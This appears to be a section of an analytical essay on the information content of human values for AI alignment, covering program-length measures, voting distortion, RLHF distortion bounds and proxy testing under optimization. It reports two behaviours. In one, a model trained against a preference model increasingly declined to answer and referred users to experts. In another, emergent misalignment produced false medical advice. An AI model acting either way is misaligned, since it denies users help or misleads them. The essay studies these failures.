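Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, come closest to measuring a whole curve in bits. The hypothesis in the title is that language models learn almost everything in pretraining, and that later training mostly brings it out. To make this precise, they define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a pretrained model θ, as

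C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

This is a rate-distortion curve that is conditional on the model:

1. Let the distortion be the amount by which a program falls short of a perfect score.
2. C(T_δ | θ) is then the fewest bits that keep the average distortion within a tolerance. It has the same form as Vereshchagin and Vitányi's curve for a single object, but it averages over many questions.
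3. The program can consult θ for free, so only information that θ lacks, or that is hard to get out of it, adds to the length.
4. Finding a program of b bits that scores δ proves that the curve is no higher than b at that score. A shorter program might exist, and no general method can find the shortest.

The researchers built programs out of compressed prompts, compressed training examples or compressed changes to the model's weights. They tried them on school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following instructions. Without a program, the three models they used scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the mathematics. Some of the results were:

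| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3, 32 billion parameters | Mathematics | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3, 32 billion | Mathematics | About 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3, 7 billion | Mathematics | 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| Olmo3, 7 billion | Instructions | 25 million bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Mathematics | 50 billion bits | 58.4% |

For the largest model, about 4,400 bits raised the score by more than 40 points, and another 1.2 million bits added only six. The number of bits this model needs to do school mathematics therefore depends on the target score. The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 are about the size of the model at 16 bits per weight, so a program of that length could contain a complete retrained copy.

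The experiments also included versions of the models that their developers had trained further. For these, program length beyond about 10,000 bits hardly mattered, because the later training had already put the necessary information into the model. The training data included examples of both the mathematics and the instruction tasks, which probably explains part of the effect.

This is good evidence that a short pointer can be enough when a model already has the relevant knowledge. But a computer can check the answers to these tasks, and nobody has drawn the same curve for human values. The count also covers only the finished program. Finding a 4,000-bit program might take thousands of worked examples. If the task were to act on people's values, people would have to supply those examples, which could contain far more bits than the program itself.

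*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) proposes a related measure that is much easier to calculate. It treats the language model as the computer and the random numbers that select its words as the program. If a prompt raises the probability that a model writes a particular text from one in a million to one in eight, the prompt is worth about 17 bits. However, the measure counts the bits for one exact text, so it corresponds to a tolerance of zero.

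### How many bits each voter must report

Voting theorists have studied the trade-off by counting the bits each voter supplies. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, assume that each voter divides one point of value among m options. Every voter answers the same question about their values, and a rule uses the answers to pick an option. A question with k possible answers takes log₂ k bits per voter, so asking for the exact value of even one option would take infinitely many bits.

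In this field, distortion means the worst-case ratio of the best option's total value to the chosen option's total value. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means voters might get only a quarter of the value they could have had.

Suppose 51 voters value option A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, while 49 voters value A at 0 and B at 1. If voters report only their favourite, A wins with a total value of 26, although B would have provided 74. Now let each voter add one bit by saying whether their favourite is worth more than 0.71 to them. A rule that credits each vote with the top of its range gives A 36 points and B 49, so B wins. Here is how the worst case grows with the number of options:

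| What each voter reports | Bits for 100 options | Worst-case distortion, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 6.6 | m² |
| Favourite, and whether its value is high or low | 7.6 | m√m |
| Full ranking | 525 | m², or about √m if the rule uses chance |
| Which of eight ranges each option's value falls in | 300 | About constant, if the number of ranges grows with log m |

A full ranking takes more bits than a rough value for each option and is less useful. It gives the exact order of options the voter hardly cares about, but not how strongly the voter feels about any of them. A long description of people's values could waste bits in the same way.

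In *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff later found the best possible trade-off, apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping the distortion at d takes about m/d bits per voter if the question is fixed in advance, and about m/d³ if it is chosen at random. Halving the distortion therefore doubles the bits with a fixed question and multiplies them by eight with a random one. If the rule can return k options and each voter benefits only from their favourite among them, the number of bits falls by a factor of k. As with the multivitamin, offering more options reduces the need to know exactly what each person wants.

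These counts assume that all voters answer the same question. The three researchers point out that if different voters can answer different questions, earlier methods keep the distortion constant with only log m bits per voter. AI developers can question people this way too. Structure in people's preferences also helps. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2020) studies a model where voters and candidates have positions in space and voters prefer nearby candidates. It shows that a randomized voting rule can keep the distortion below 3 for any number of candidates, even when voters name only their favourite.

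### When more comparisons don't help

Developers usually collect comparisons between answers, and the kind of information they collect may matter more than the number of bits. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply distortion, a measure from voting theory, to training on such comparisons. They assume that each person's value for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that someone who values A by x more than B picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). A higher β means people choose more consistently.

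Different populations can produce the same comparison data. With β = 5, suppose 65% of people value A at 0.4 and B at 0, while 35% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 57.5% of comparisons, even though B has the higher average value. A would also win 57.5% if everyone valued it about 0.06 more than B. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish these cases, so any method will sometimes choose the option with the lower average value.

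Gölz and colleagues prove that every method then has a worst-case distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)):

| β | How often people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one | Distortion that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 |

Inconsistent choices are better for measuring how strong a preference is. When people choose inconsistently, the share who pick A roughly tracks how much better A is on average, whereas when they choose consistently, a moderate preference looks almost the same as a strong one.

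Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for answers that do well in comparisons against any rival, comes very close to this lower limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, as though they came from a single person, and its worst-case distortion is at least about β. When the trained model must also stay close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit if the compared answers are drawn in a correlated way.

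A conclusion like Cao's does hold here. More labels can't remove the loss, because the missing information is about how people differ. Repeated comparisons from the same person would help, since they can reveal how strongly that person feels. These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't measure how much welfare current systems lose.

### Are human values low-dimensional?

Some people in AI safety argue that human values are much easier to learn because they vary along only a few dimensions, perhaps ten. In one calculation, a standard formula for learning someone's goals from their behavior gives about 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 dimensions and roughly 200 times fewer for ten.

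The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, but fewer might also be enough, so the 20 billion figure doesn't show that complicated values are unlearnable. The number is also inversely proportional to the square of the allowed error, so accepting ten times as much error cuts it by a factor of 100, nearly as much as removing 990 of the dimensions.

Some evidence supports the claim. Statistical analyses of preference data suggest that a few combinations of features capture most of the variation in people's choices. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure computer code also led it to give false medical advice and praise Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this change, so the model may represent good and bad behaviour on something like a common scale.

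Critics reply that a direction is only a pointer. A model might also have a single direction for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. In the forgiving world with 1,000 considerations, if ten factors determine all the weights and the receiver already knows them, about 12 bits per person secure 90% of the value. If the receiver doesn't know the factors, describing them takes roughly another 12,000 bits, ten times as many as listing one person's weights directly. Using the factors therefore takes fewer bits overall only if the same description serves more than about ten people, or if the receiver has already learned the factors from other data.

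One defender of the claim answers that the whole concept still can't be enormous, because a model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes and its representation of goodness takes up only part of that. Eight gigabytes is a reasonable upper limit on the length of a decent approximation, and it falls within Dearnaley's range. But it is also 64 billion bits, so the values could still be quite complicated.

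The larger problem is that these analyses measure variation in people's choices. Everyone needs oxygen, so choices between chatbot answers hardly ever reveal that need, and it won't show up as a dimension. Ten dimensions could explain 95% of that variation and still leave out something whose absence would ruin the future. One proposed test checks whether predictions of people's choices stop improving after about 150 comparisons, as they might with ten dimensions. A plateau could show that people disagree in simple ways, but it would be much weaker evidence about what they all take for granted.

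### Ordinary cases and strong optimization

Most of these studies score a description on fairly ordinary cases, which may include none of the rare options that a strong optimizer would pick. A short calculation shows how large a test would have to be:

1. Suppose an optimizer applies b bits of selection, so it chooses from the top 1/2ᵇ of options.
2. If the proxy badly overrates that large a share of the options, they could fill the entire top group.
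3. A useful test therefore has to show that badly overrated options are rarer than 1/2ᵇ.
4. If a proxy passes N random test cases without a mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/N.
5. So the test needs about 3 × 2ᵇ cases.

| Random cases passed without a mistake | Bits of selection covered |
|---|---|
| 65 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 |
| 3 million | 20 |
| 3 billion | 30 |

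Findeis and colleagues tested their principles on 65 pairs at a time, and Kundu and colleagues used about 1,000 questions per trait. Neither came close to a perfect score on every test. Even a perfect score would help only if the optimizer chose from the same mix of options as the one in the test. An agreement rate also doesn't distinguish overrated options from underrated ones, although underrated options do less harm.

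Searching for difficult cases, as Zhang and colleagues did, finds rare problems much faster than random sampling. But their method relies on models disagreeing, so it can miss a mistake that all the models share.

In the "good for humanity" experiment, Kundu and colleagues then trained a language model to get high scores from the preference model that had done so well on ordinary comparisons. The language model seemed to be at its best after about 250 training steps. After that, it increasingly told users to consult human experts instead of answering, and people rated it as less and less helpful. The researchers avoided this by adding 97,706 human judgments of helpfulness to the preference model's training data. Those judgments could carry up to 97,706 bits from people, compared with perhaps a thousand in the nine sentences about humanity.
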